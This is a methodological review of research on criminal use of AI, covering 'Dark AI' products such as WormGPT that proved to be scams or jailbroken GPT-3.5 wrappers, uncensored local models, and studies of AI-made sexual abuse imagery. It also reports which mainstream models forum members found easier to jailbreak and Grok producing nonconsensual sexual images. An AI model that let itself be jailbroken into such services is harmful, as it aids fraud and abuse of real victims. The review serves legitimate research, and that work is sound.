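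Posts written by AI raise a different problem, because a real member may post words and experiences that are partly invented. A member who asks a chatbot to write a tutorial may post it without trying the method, and a spammer can fill a board with plausible replies. Both add to the number of posts about AI. Programs meant to detect AI-written text miss some of it and flag some human writing, especially with short posts and second-language writers, so a researcher should not exclude posts based on these programs alone. A safer method is to look for accounts that post faster than a person could or repeat the same structure across many threads, and to report the results with and without those accounts.

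### Can a market full of cheats work?

Herley and Florêncio built their argument on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car trade, in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. A simple version of his model runs as follows:

1. Products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their sellers, and all values are equally common. Each product is worth half as much again to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides.
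2. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. If the price is $60, only sellers whose products are worth $60 or less to them will sell.
3. The average product on offer is then worth $30 to its seller and $45 to a buyer, so a sensible buyer will not pay $60.
4. The same happens at every other price, because the average product is always worth a quarter less to buyers than it costs. Nobody trades.

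Chat channels for stolen cards seemed to fit this model even better than used cars did. A buyer could not tell whether a card was real, how much money it gave access to, or how many other people had bought the same number. There were no refunds, and a seller exposed as a ripper could return under a new nickname.

Herley and Florêncio call the resulting loss a "ripper tax" and show how large it might be. They assume that fraud on a stolen card would yield $350 if banks stopped none of it, that banks stop 90%, and that buyers want to double their money. A working card is then worth $35. If cards sell for $3.50 and a share *q* of them come from rippers, then:

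35 × (1 − *q*) − 3.50 = 3.50, so *q* = 0.8

Four in five cards would come from rippers. Of every 1,000 sales, rippers would collect $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

This is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on how much fraud banks are assumed to stop. If they stop 95%, *q* falls to 0.6. If they stop 98%, a card is worth $7 and the same equation gives no rippers. Herley and Florêncio acknowledge that they could not estimate the real share, since none of the studies they drew on had observed a sale being completed.

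They conclude that cybercrime has two tiers. Organised groups deal repeatedly with partners they trust and avoid the tax, so they make most of the money. This leaves the open channels to newcomers, people looking for partners, people with goods they cannot turn into cash, and rippers. If this is right, a busy open market is weak evidence of how much serious criminals earn.

In 2010, a hacking group leaked the database of the Carders.de forum, including a year of posts and private messages. Allodi and colleagues used the data to check whether the forum's safeguards had worked. On average, banned members had higher reputation scores than other members. New members were supposed to write five posts before entering the public market, but more than half of the traders there had entered sooner. The 205 accounts banned as rippers (scammers) received about as many private approaches as normal traders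 did, so buyers apparently could not tell them apart.

People still traded there, which the simple version of Akerlof's model would not predict. Allodi and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen private conversations and found that 43 were about a trade and 27 ended in an agreement. They could not see whether the goods arrived.

The Russian market they joined, which they call HackMarket.ru, had stricter rules. Applicants had to prove that they owned accounts on other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could change someone's reputation, and by no more than five points a day. A buyer who felt cheated could take the case to the administrators, who asked both sides for chat logs and payment records. In one case, where $2,800 was in dispute, the seller argued for 29 days and lost. In another, where $1,400 was in dispute, the seller showed that he had never collected the payment,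 and the administrators took no action.

Reputation on HackMarket.ru rose with a member's rank, and members banned or labelled as scammers had the lowest scores. But members may have marked a scammer down only after the administrators exposed him, in which case the score would not have warned his earlier victims. The evidence is also limited because Allodi and colleagues had no access to the site's private messages and describe only three trials in detail.

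Markets on Tor also reduce the risk by holding the buyer's payment and publishing reviews. In *Plug and Prey*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied eight of these markets from 2011 to 2017, using about 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions. They estimated that cybercrime goods and services brought in at least $15 million. So strangers can trade on these markets, but the sum is modest for six years on some of the largest markets of the time. The researchers expected standard products, such as stolen accounts, to suit anonymous markets, and made-to-order products, such as custom malware, to sell through smaller groups with more trust.

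Herley and Florêncio were right that cheating is common and that open trade is a poor guide to criminal income, but their model fits unregulated chat channels better than markets with working safeguards. Before relying on a forum's posts, a researcher should check whether its administrators punish cheats and whether banned members have worse scores.

### Why asking prices overstate income

An asking price is what a seller hopes to get. The security company Symantec added up the asking prices of all the stolen cards it had seen advertised and got $163 million. It put their potential value at $5.3 billion by assuming thieves would take $350 from every card. Herley and Florêncio assumed instead that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gives $82 million. They considered even this figure high.

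Average asking prices are biased upward because they include the highest-priced sellers, who often make the fewest sales. The averages also include listings from rippers, scammers who have nothing to sell.

Some listings show absurdly high "holding prices" because the product is out of stock and the seller isn't trying to attract buyers. Suppose a seller has sold 40 subscriptions at $30 each, for $1,200 in total, and has 40 reviews. If the seller then raises the price to $10,000 and a crawler visits that day, multiplying the price by the number of reviews gives a revenue estimate of $400,000.

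Van Wegberg and colleagues corrected holding prices with a rule from an earlier study before they estimated revenue. A researcher with repeated snapshots can also match each review to the price at the time and manually check any listing whose price suddenly rises tenfold or more. With a single snapshot, the best remedy is to compare the listing with similar products and report the total with and without suspicious listings.

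Reviews are a reasonable stand-in for sales on markets where only buyers can post them. But anyone can reply to an advertisement on a forum, so praise in the seller's thread may come from the seller or the seller's friends. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the pages where sellers advertised Dark AI. Complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD appeared in other discussions, so a study that collected only the advertisements would have missed them.

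### Following the payments

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment. If a trader gives a payment address, a researcher can look for a transfer of the right amount at about the right time. Vu and colleagues used Bitcoin payments to check trades that members of Hack Forums had recorded as contracts. A matching transfer is much stronger evidence than a review because someone had to send real money.

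Matching posts to payments covers only part of the trade. Many deals never show a payment address, and members also use services such as PayPal, which do not publish transactions. A missing payment may therefore mean that the trade never happened or that the buyer paid by another method. Matches can also be false, because a busy address may receive a similar sum on the same day by chance, or the payment may come from the seller's own second account.

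WormGPT shows how much payment records can add. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that its seller used, and counted what came in between 20 July and 12 September 2023:

| Currency | Payments | Total | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | $26,783 | $992 |
| Ethereum | 57 | $1,542 | $27 |
| Both | 84 | $28,325 | $337 |

The product that newspapers treated as a major new threat received 84 known payments in under two months, from at most 84 customers if each transfer came from one person. The seller could have had other payment addresses, so the seller's total income may have been higher.

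Lin and colleagues write that the amounts were consistent with the product's prices, but this is hard to see from the averages. They list a price of €109 a month, or roughly $120 at the time. The average Bitcoin payment was about eight times the monthly price, which longer subscriptions or special orders might explain. The average Ethereum payment was less than a quarter of the monthly price, so many of those 57 transfers must have been too small to buy a month's access. A list of the individual payments beside the prices on offer would show whether they match.

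The $28,325 is also not evidence that anyone used WormGPT. Lin and colleagues paid for it and never received access. Other people on the forums reported the same, so at least part of the money came from other buyers who were cheated.

### What buyers of Dark AI received

The most direct way to check an advertisement is to obtain the product. Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine markets and forums, dated from November 2022 to October 2023. They searched for 145 terms related to language models, filtered the results with GPT-4 and read the remaining listings. Only 25 listings, 11 of them from one vendor, offered a malicious AI service. These listings advertised 14 products.

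Of the 212 "malicious services" in the study's headline figure, 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot with custom instructions. To count as malicious, a bot had to pass an automatic filter for unsafe language and then give a properly formed answer to a harmful request at least once in three tries. Code counted as properly formed if it compiled, even if it did no damage. The count therefore shows that these 198 bots would answer a harmful request, but not that criminals had used them.

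The researchers asked for a free trial of each of the 14 commercial products and paid if the seller refused. They obtained nine and tested each with 31 prompts, running every prompt three times.

| Product | Advertised price | What the researchers found | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Probably OpenAI's GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Probably OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% |
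| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Probably an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 5% |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Took payment, gave no access | – |
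| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Took payment, gave no access | – |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Took payment, gave no access | – |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | Seller refused to sell | – |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | Not obtained | – |

Six of the seven products with an identified model were wrappers that passed customers' messages to OpenAI's models. The study classes three of these six as "uncensored" because they used older Davinci models with weak safeguards, so the label does not mean that criminals had trained their own model.

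The researchers identified four of the models from source code, network traffic or the page that hosted the chatbot. For the three marked "probably", they trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models and used it to predict which one had written the product's answers. The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87 in testing, but it could only choose among those six, so it would have given a wrong answer for any other model. Other clues supported its predictions. For example, DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, and DarkGPT stopped working after OpenAI retired that model in January 2024.

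BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive product, delivered nothing. Among the products that worked, Evil-GPT, at $10, did far better than BadGPT, at $120 a month. Free trials were a better sign of honesty than price. The researchers obtained all three products that offered a trial copy, but only six of the 11 that did not. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Akerlof's model, since a trial is one of the few ways an honest seller can prove quality.

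Code that compiles may still be useless. Lin and colleagues asked for programs to exploit two specific flaws in a call-centre system and set up a copy of that system to test them. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Many just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Seven of 39 programs succeeded on a training site with deliberately simple weaknesses.

The products' phishing emails were not very convincing either. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Participants also mistook more than a third of genuine emails for phishing, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. The survey hid sender addresses, which people normally use to spot phishing.

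These results are still good evidence of how honest the trade was in 2023, but weak evidence of what a Dark AI subscription could do in 2026, because a wrapper improves whenever its seller switches to a better model. Product tests are also limited because a seller who suspects that a buyer is a researcher may send a weaker version or refuse to sell.

Advertisements can also outlast the products they describe. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still online, but only four of the nine products the researchers had obtained still worked. WormGPT's operators had announced its closure, blaming media attention, yet its sales website was still up in June 2024. In the threads Dupont and colleagues studied from the first seven months of 2025, forum members still named WormGPT more often than any other malicious tool, in 13 of the 50 threads about such tools. Anyone can reuse the name, so those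 13 threads may not be about the original product, or even all about the same product.

Members sometimes work out what they are being sold. In one of those threads, a member described GhostGPT as a jailbroken version of ChatGPT that customers reached through Telegram. This description matches the pattern in Lin and colleagues' tests, but it is one person's opinion, and nobody in the thread reported testing it.

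### Searching for uncensored models by name

Sellers can download a model and run it themselves instead of relying on OpenAI, and many free models have few or no safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for such models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Starting from examples they had already labelled, they traced which models were built from which others and identified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all 84 were uncensored.

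The team then looked for these models on Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. They turned the models' names into 1,124 search terms and collected 16,106 matching listings. After filtering these for terms about language models and reading the rest, they kept 32, or 0.2%.

The low percentage mainly reflects how imprecise the search was, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the forums' trade. The 16,106 were search results, and many model names are ordinary words, such as "Dolphin" and "Capybara", which probably matched posts about other things. The 13,353 listings in *Malla* also seem to be search results, so 25 out of 13,353 is not a market share either.

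Of the 32 listings, 20 promoted applications and 12 contained advice from experienced users on running an uncensored model at home, often as a free substitute for products like WormGPT. This suggests that the market for Dark AI stayed small partly because buyers with some technical skill had little need of a seller and could avoid the risk of a ripper.

The search could find only posts that named a model already on the list, so the 32 listings are a minimum. Sellers have good reason to leave the name out, because a customer who knows it can download the model for free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an example from outside the forums, a role-play service called Muah.AI that relabelled two downloaded models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". The researchers identified the models only from users' discussions.

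Even when a listing names its model, the name is only the seller's claim. Some advertisements for WormGPT said that it ran on GPT-J-6B, a free model from 2021. The forum search recorded such claims without testing them, and Lin and colleagues could not check this one in 2023 because they never received access to WormGPT.

Download counts are even weaker evidence of crime. The most popular model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. It counts as uncensored because its developer released it without safety training, as a general-purpose base for others to build on. Most people who downloaded it were probably ordinary developers, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

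### Comparing public posts with private messages

Leaked private messages can show what people said when they were not advertising. Allodi and colleagues used those from Carders.de to test whether buyers avoided rippers, which no public post could have shown. They counted unsolicited messages to each trader as a sign of interest.

Leaked private chats could help test whether skilled offenders hide their use of AI. In 2025 somebody leaked the internal chats of the ransomware group Black Basta. A researcher could search them for the names of AI tools, read each match to see what the member did with the tool, and compare the results with public Russian-language threads from the same months. If members described routine use in private that hardly appeared in public, forum studies would be underestimating adoption among skilled groups. If the chats contained the same mix of curiosity and complaint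 as the forums, secrecy would be a less convincing explanation for the lack of impressive examples.

Leaked messages from one group cannot show how criminals in general use AI. A leak usually comes from an enemy or an unhappy insider, who may have removed or altered some messages, so researchers should check details such as payment addresses and dates of attacks against other records. A chat log that never mentions AI is also weak evidence that the group doesn't use it, because a member who uses a chatbot to correct his English has no reason to tell his colleagues.

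People also lie in private messages. A seller on Carders.de had as much reason to exaggerate to a buyer in private as in a public advertisement, and a member of a criminal group may tell the boss that a tool is finished when it is not. Private messages are most useful when both sides want the same thing, such as getting a program to work. Using them also raises the same ethical problems as using any leaked data.

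### Arrest records and interviews

Court files can contain evidence that forum posts lack, such as a suspect's real name, bank records and the contents of a seized computer. A researcher can start from a forum account whose owner claimed to use AI and look for a prosecution, or start from a prosecution and look for the suspect's posts. The second approach is more practical because few accounts lead to a prosecution.

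Researchers can infer almost nothing from the lack of an arrest about whether a claim was true. The people police catch are probably more careless or more prominent than the rest, and the first statements about them are allegations. Even a full court file may not mention AI, because prosecutors in a fraud case have to prove that the suspect deceived someone for gain and seldom need to establish which program wrote the messages.

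Interviews can fill some of these gaps. In *Interviewing cybercrime offenders*, Hutchings and Holt studied six researchers, including themselves, who had interviewed hackers and online fraudsters. The researchers valued interviews for correcting myths and raising questions they had not thought to ask, but found offenders hard to recruit. Potential participants often suspected that the interviewer worked for the police.

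Samples are small as a result. Several studies had fewer than 20 participants. One researcher took two years and eight recruitment methods to reach 54, seven of whom came from interviews that journalists had already published or broadcast. Another pair took ten years to reach 80. Samples this small cannot show what share of offenders use AI, particularly when many participants are referred by earlier contacts, as 25 of the 54 were, because those contacts tend to know people like themselves.

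The interviewers also described some offenders as mischievous, so their accounts need checking. Many researchers combine interviews with forum posts, court documents and conversations with police or security staff. Hutchings and Holt warn against treating one of these sources as the truth and judging the others by it, since each comes from people with their own purposes. For example, a police officer who calls an AI tool dangerous and a user who calls it a toy may both be honest.

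Former customers would be the most useful people to interview about Dark AI, because they no longer have a product to promote. They can say whether the chatbot ever arrived, what they tried to do with it and why they stopped paying. An interviewer can ask for the date and amount of a payment and look for it in the public record of the currency they used.

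## Studying communities that make sexual images with AI

Some people use AI to make sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent, and trade the images on forums. Studying these forums requires different methods from those used for hacking and fraud. A post may contain the harmful image itself, which an analyst can count directly, whereas a post about an AI-written phishing email does not show that anyone sent the email. But in many countries, a researcher who saves a sexual image of a child commits a crime.

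General studies of AI and cybercrime can miss this misuse altogether. Dupont and colleagues, for example, excluded sexual images from their sample.

### Who may examine the images

Three UK laws cover child abuse images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making or distributing an indecent photograph of a child, or a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 bans possession of either. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans possession of "prohibited images", such as drawings and cartoons. Realistic AI images count as pseudo-photographs and unrealistic ones can count as prohibited images, so the UK did not need a new law to cover them.

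A legitimate reason is a defence to possession but not to making an image, and English courts treat downloading as making. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer argued that he had collected images for research. The court accepted that research could justify possession, but only for a genuine researcher who had no alternative. Another defence protects people who need to copy an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

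An agreement between prosecutors and police, based on that defence, covers the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), the organisation has legal permission to view, assess and keep such images. Universities do not have this permission by default.

US federal law has no general exemption for research. Prosecutors can use child abuse image laws if an AI image depicts a real child, and obscenity laws if it is entirely artificial. A US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made material, but a researcher would be unwise to rely on this, because it can be impossible to tell whether an image shows a real child. Some EU member states do not ban AI-made child abuse images, and in March 2026 EU institutions were still negotiating a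 directive to ban them.

The UK has also banned AI models made to produce these images. The offence, which the government announced in February 2025, covers possessing, making or supplying such a model. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes the ban as law by October 2026, with a maximum sentence of five years. A crawler that skips images but saves every other file on a forum could therefore still put its operator at legal risk.

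A separate UK plan would let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* welcomes the plan but notes that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release. Academics who want to run such tests would need to be designated or work with a partner that is.

### Two counts from the same forum

IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) counted 20,254 AI images posted to one dark web forum in September 2023. Staff set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts assessed the remaining 11,108 in a combined 87.5 hours, about 28 seconds per image. They judged whether each image broke UK law and, if so, whether it looked like a photograph.

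IWF's July 2024 *AI CSAM Report Update* repeated the count on the same forum for 30 days in March and April 2024. This time the analysts removed duplicates and assessed every remaining image.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 (those most likely to be criminal) | 12,148 (all unique images) |
| Criminal, realistic | 2,562 | 2,985 |
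| Criminal, unrealistic | 416 | 527 |
| Criminal share of images assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Criminal share of images posted | 15% | 25% |

The rise from 27% to 29% is misleading because the analysts assessed only the most suspicious images in 2023 but all unique images in 2024. As a share of everything posted, criminal images rose from 15% to 25%. Their number rose by 18%, even though members posted 31% fewer AI images overall.

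Both totals are probably too low. In 2023 the analysts left out 390 images because they could not tell whether the person shown was a child or an adult. They could also have missed AI images that members passed off as real photographs. Such misses become more likely as the technology improves. The share of assessed images realistic enough to pass as photographs rose from 82% to 90% between the two counts.

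The results cover one forum, whose members mostly preferred images of girls and less severe material. A few regular creators posted large batches, so one person's habits could affect the totals. The most severe legal category grew from 22% to 32% of the realistic criminal images, which the IWF suggests could reflect better technology and growing expertise. But the group of regular creators had partly changed between the counts, and one new creator could have caused much of the increase. Counting images by account would help separate these explanations.

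The IWF did not name the forum, so other researchers cannot repeat the count. Withholding the name is easier to justify than it would be for a hacking forum, because the name could lead readers to illegal images.

### The latest figures

The IWF's newer totals are not a continuation of the earlier forum counts. They come from its hotline, which handles public reports and material its own analysts find.

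| Period | Reports with realistic AI images | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January–June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the IWF total of 15,036 images and videos over two years. The 2026 figure, from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), covers still images only.

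The size of the increase in 2025 depends on what is counted. Reports rose by 154%, but the combined number of images and videos rose by only about 15%, because the average report contained 16 items, down from 36. Videos increased more than 260-fold, from 13. Analysts noted that several freely available video models came out that year and thought offenders might be switching from still images to video, which fits the fall in still images.

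The hotline found 40% more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The 2025 total was low, but the half-year figure is also about 80% above the average for six months of 2024.

It is harder to say how much more offenders are making. IWF acknowledges that its video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. These factors can strongly affect the figures. IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* counts 74 AI reports that the hotline acted on between April and September 2024, of which 58 came from the public and 73 concerned the open web. The count therefore describes what people came across on ordinary websites and includes almost nothing from forums like the one in the two counts.

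The hotline totals also do not show how many children the images depict. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

Reports from children are also useful evidence. According to InternetUA, a UK service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves had received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake or altered by October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This figure does not depend on where analysts search, though it may rise as more children learn about the service.

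IWF analysts still monitor forums, and in December 2025 they found 202 AI models on one dark web forum, including some that could reproduce the faces of known victims. The 2023 study had found just over 100 posts in which users of one forum claimed to share such models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts models and the other counts posts, possibly on different forums.

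### Reading the discussions without the images

Davy and Lundrigan, of Anglia Ruskin University, avoided the problem of access in *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material* by searching a company's text-only archive of dark web forums about child sexual exploitation. An ethics committee approved the study.

Researchers searched English-language material from 2023 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 19,951 results, including 9,675 links and 9,238 posts. The posts made up 1.3% of all English posts on the forums that year. AI came up on ten forums, but more than a third of the results were from one of them.

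Davy and Lundrigan read 600 of the results closely. They found that members used guides and videos to teach themselves to make images, asked experienced creators for help and encouraged others to try. Some shared real abuse images for use in training models. Other members disliked AI images because no real child was involved, and some wanted forums to ban AI images. The IWF's forum counts could not have shown these disagreements or how beginners learn.

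The study does not show how common each attitude was. Davy and Lundrigan conclude that members were appreciative overall, but they give no counts and do not explain how they chose the 600 results. Their search also missed posts that named an image tool without mentioning AI. They found that some creators moved on to more severe material, and quote one member's post as an example. This finding is consistent with the increase in the IWF's second count, but neither study followed individual creators over time.

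The researchers quoted members almost word for word, removing usernames, offensive language and the names of identifiable people. On these forums, paraphrasing would protect readers as well as members, since someone who traced an exact quotation might find illegal images beside it.

### The MrDeepFakes marketplace

Researchers have had more freedom to study fake sexual images of adults, which were legal to view in many countries. MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for such videos, and its forum let members request videos, hire creators and discuss techniques. Han, Li, Kumar and Durumeric (2025) studied it in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. In November 2023 the site had about 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

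That is roughly 11 videos per person, so a count of videos greatly overstates the number of victims. It also doesn't measure how badly each one was affected, since a single video sent to someone's family or employer can do serious harm. The researchers also found that the site rarely enforced its rules, including one that limited videos to celebrities, so anyone who relied on that rule would have misjudged who was at risk.

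MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. Its operators announced that a service provider had permanently cut them off and that they had lost data. Nobody can repeat the study on the live site, and the site's closure does not show that the creators stopped. A follow-up study might also face new legal limits. The IWF notes that South Korea, for example, has made it a crime to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes.

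### Checking images automatically

Some research questions can't be answered without examining the images. In *Measuring eWhoring* (2019), Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues studied a fraud in which offenders pose as someone else in sexual chats and sell pictures to the people they deceive. Hughes and colleagues note that the pictures are often stolen. To find out where the pictures came from, Pastrana's team examined image packs that members had shared on ten forums.

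They designed the process so that the researchers would see as little as possible:

1. Software collected the images from links in forum threads.
2. A matching system called PhotoDNA converted each image into a digital fingerprint and compared it with those of known child abuse images. The team reported matches to the IWF.
3. Other software separated nude images from harmless ones, such as screenshots of earnings, so that researchers did not have to look at pornography.
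4. A reverse image search looked for other websites where the remaining pictures had appeared.

Some of the pictures matched known child abuse images, even though members traded the packs for a fraud that normally involves impersonating adults. Any team that automatically downloads images from a fraud forum should therefore expect to find such images and agree on a procedure with a hotline before it starts.

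Matching images against lists of known images now offers less protection. PhotoDNA recognises copies of listed images, even after small changes, but a newly generated image is not on any list, so the lack of a match does not show that an image is legal. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving only text and asking a hotline to assess any images they need classified.

### Can prices show whether safeguards work?

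Hughes, Collier and Thomas propose a measure that requires no images. They found a 2023 forum advertisement for fake nude pictures of "any girl" at $1 each, with discounts for larger orders. They reason that if people pay for these pictures, safeguards on AI tools must be stopping some of them from making their own. Researchers could track prices over time as a rough sign of how well some safeguards work.

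Prices are useful to study because they appear in ordinary forum text, which researchers can collect legally and check against archived posts. But one advertisement cannot establish a trend, and prices depend on much more than safeguards. They could fall because more sellers enter the market or computing gets cheaper, and rise because police arrest sellers or the pictures improve. Many sellers can also use freely available models with no safeguards. Their prices then reflect the skill and equipment needed to run those models, regardless of how strict commercial chatbots have become.

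The advertised price also depends on the size of the order. The same seller charged $8 for 10 pictures, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90, or 80 to 83 cents each. A researcher who compared the single-picture price from one month with a bulk price from the next would wrongly conclude that prices had fallen by 20%.

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. Hughes, Collier and Thomas distinguish clearly between the harm from a tool like this, which anyone can use, and the harm from one that takes effort to misuse. The episode supports their view that safeguards matter, but it also shows a weakness in measuring safeguards by price. When a popular tool makes the images for free, customers have no reason to pay forum sellers, who may stop advertising. Researchers would then have no prices to record just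 as the number of images rises sharply. A price series should therefore record a free alternative as a price of zero and note when sellers disappear.

Grok also offers a way to test whether prices rise and fall with the strength of safeguards. In January 2026, X limited image generation in public posts to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. If the idea is right, forum prices for similar pictures should have dropped when Grok made them easily available and recovered after these restrictions. Researchers could check this by comparing archived advertisements from several sellers for orders of the same size. They should not order pictures of real people to test the service, since that would create the harm they are studying.

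Even a successful test would not apply to every community. IWF analysts saw members of dark web child abuse forums warn one another against cloud services such as Grok because the provider could trace them, and some forums banned users who tried these services. These offenders prefer models they can run on their own computers, so stricter safeguards on Grok would probably have little effect on what they make or any prices they charge.

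## What forum studies have found about AI in cybercrime

Two studies published in 2026 examined how members of hacking and fraud forums discuss AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched the open forums in CrimeBB up to 10 December 2025, then extended the search to 10 July 2026 in a revised version of their paper. Dupont and colleagues read 163 threads from January to July 2025, many from forums that vet their members. Both teams found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed hacking.

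Hughes, Collier and Thomas compared the forum posts they read with two imagined futures. In the first, the Stand-Alone Complex, AI agents let one person do the work of a whole criminal group. In the second, Vibercrime, offenders use AI for coding and routine administration but keep the same business models. They found small elements of both.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

Up to the end of 2025, members of the open forums mainly used AI for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud. Some build websites, push them up Google's search results and earn money from advertisements. From 2024 they complained that this income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google had put AI summaries above its results. Many responded by using chatbots to write more pages, hoping to make up for lower earnings per page. One member suggested producing hundreds of pages by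 copying a directory of local doctors and having a language model turn each entry into sentences.

These schemes still took work. Members edited the text to make it sound human and released it slowly so that platforms would not ban them. Those who sold AI-written ebooks copied each chapter from the chatbot into a document by hand. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

Members who run romance scams and eWhoring used AI to chat with more victims at once, to make more convincing pictures and voices, and to pass identity checks when opening fake accounts. One claimed to answer victims in real time with a cloned voice and occasionally fake a video call. But members also blamed AI for hurting the trade, because they thought some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead and the rest had become more suspicious. Some advised charging extra for contact with a real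 person.

A claim that cybercriminals have adopted AI may therefore refer largely to spammers. Filling the web with poor articles breaks Google's rules but is not always a crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found much less adoption in areas that are clearly criminal. They saw almost no discussion of using AI agents to run botnets or launder money, and they found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. Talk of deepfakes in corporate fraud mostly repeated the news. They suspect that more professional groups, which do not discuss their work on these forums, carry out that kind of fraud.

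### Why beginners gained little

Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no significant evidence that beginners had used Dark AI to learn hacking or build working tools. Forum members who praised chatbots for coding were mostly describing work for their day jobs or hobby projects. They said a user had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes.

Skilled members have a reason to say this, because their status depends on skill. The researchers interpret some of these posts as attempts to protect the value that hackers place on expertise. But in 2026 many newcomers were also still writing that they could not get anything useful out of AI tools.

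Other reasons have little to do with the quality of the tools. A beginner can already buy or download a ready-made script, so they don't need a chatbot to write a new one. Many newcomers also join a forum for company and a sense of belonging. One member wrote that they came to the forum for people, and that there were plenty of websites for talking to a chatbot.

Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024, and those that forum members shared usually stopped working within a week. Members turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak continues to work, but found these models slower and much less capable. Interest in Dark AI had been falling since early 2024. When one product closed, its apparent developers told members that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do at least as well.

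Hughes, Collier and Thomas conclude from this that safeguards work even when people can get around them, because the extra effort makes it hard to run a business on a jailbreak. The argument is convincing for schemes that need thousands of answers a day. It is weaker for someone who needs a model to write one program, since a jailbreak that lasts three days may be enough. Safeguards also do little to stop the help members valued most, such as fixing ordinary code, because those requests look harmless.

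### Doubts and expertise on the vetted forums

Dupont and colleagues report how often each subject came up and describe some of their percentages as shares of conversations. The figures do not correspond to whole numbers out of 163 threads, but they are consistent with a total of 250 coded instances, with some threads coded more than once. The last column of the table is calculated from that total.

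| Subject | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Specific criminal AI tools and how well they work | 16.4% | 41 |
| Jailbreaking mainstream models | 12.8% | 32 |
| Getting the best out of mainstream models for crime | 8.8% | 22 |
| Doubts that AI is really useful | 8.8% | 22 |
| Complaints about low-quality AI content | 4.8% | 12 |
| Offers to build or host custom AI | 4.0% | 10 |
| Fear that AI services expose their users | 3.2% | 8 |
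| Free or stolen subscriptions | 2.8% | 7 |
| Plans for free criminal AI | 1.6% | 4 |
| Requests for developers or other resources | 0.8% | 2 |
| Outright rejection of AI | 0.8% | 2 |

The remaining 88 instances concern new criminal uses, curiosity and learning. The numbers are small, so one or two more threads could change the ranking of the less common subjects.

Mainstream tools drew the most interest. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT. Members considered DeepSeek easier to jailbreak than its American rivals, and Claude harder. One seller charged $80 each for Google accounts that came with a subscription worth $250 a month.

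Members responded less favorably to the 27 criminal products they named. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added, which matches the results of product tests in 2023. They also worried that a seller could secretly copy the data a buyer stole. They were wary of mainstream services too, because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic passed information to the police.

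Forum members had more ambitious ideas for fraud than for malware. They discussed chatbots for rehearsing scam calls, assistants that suggest replies while a victim is on the line, and agents that negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. In March 2025, the administrators of Exploit.in added an AI section after several members asked for one. These discussions are evidence of ideas and demand, but they do not show that anyone had a working ransomware negotiator.

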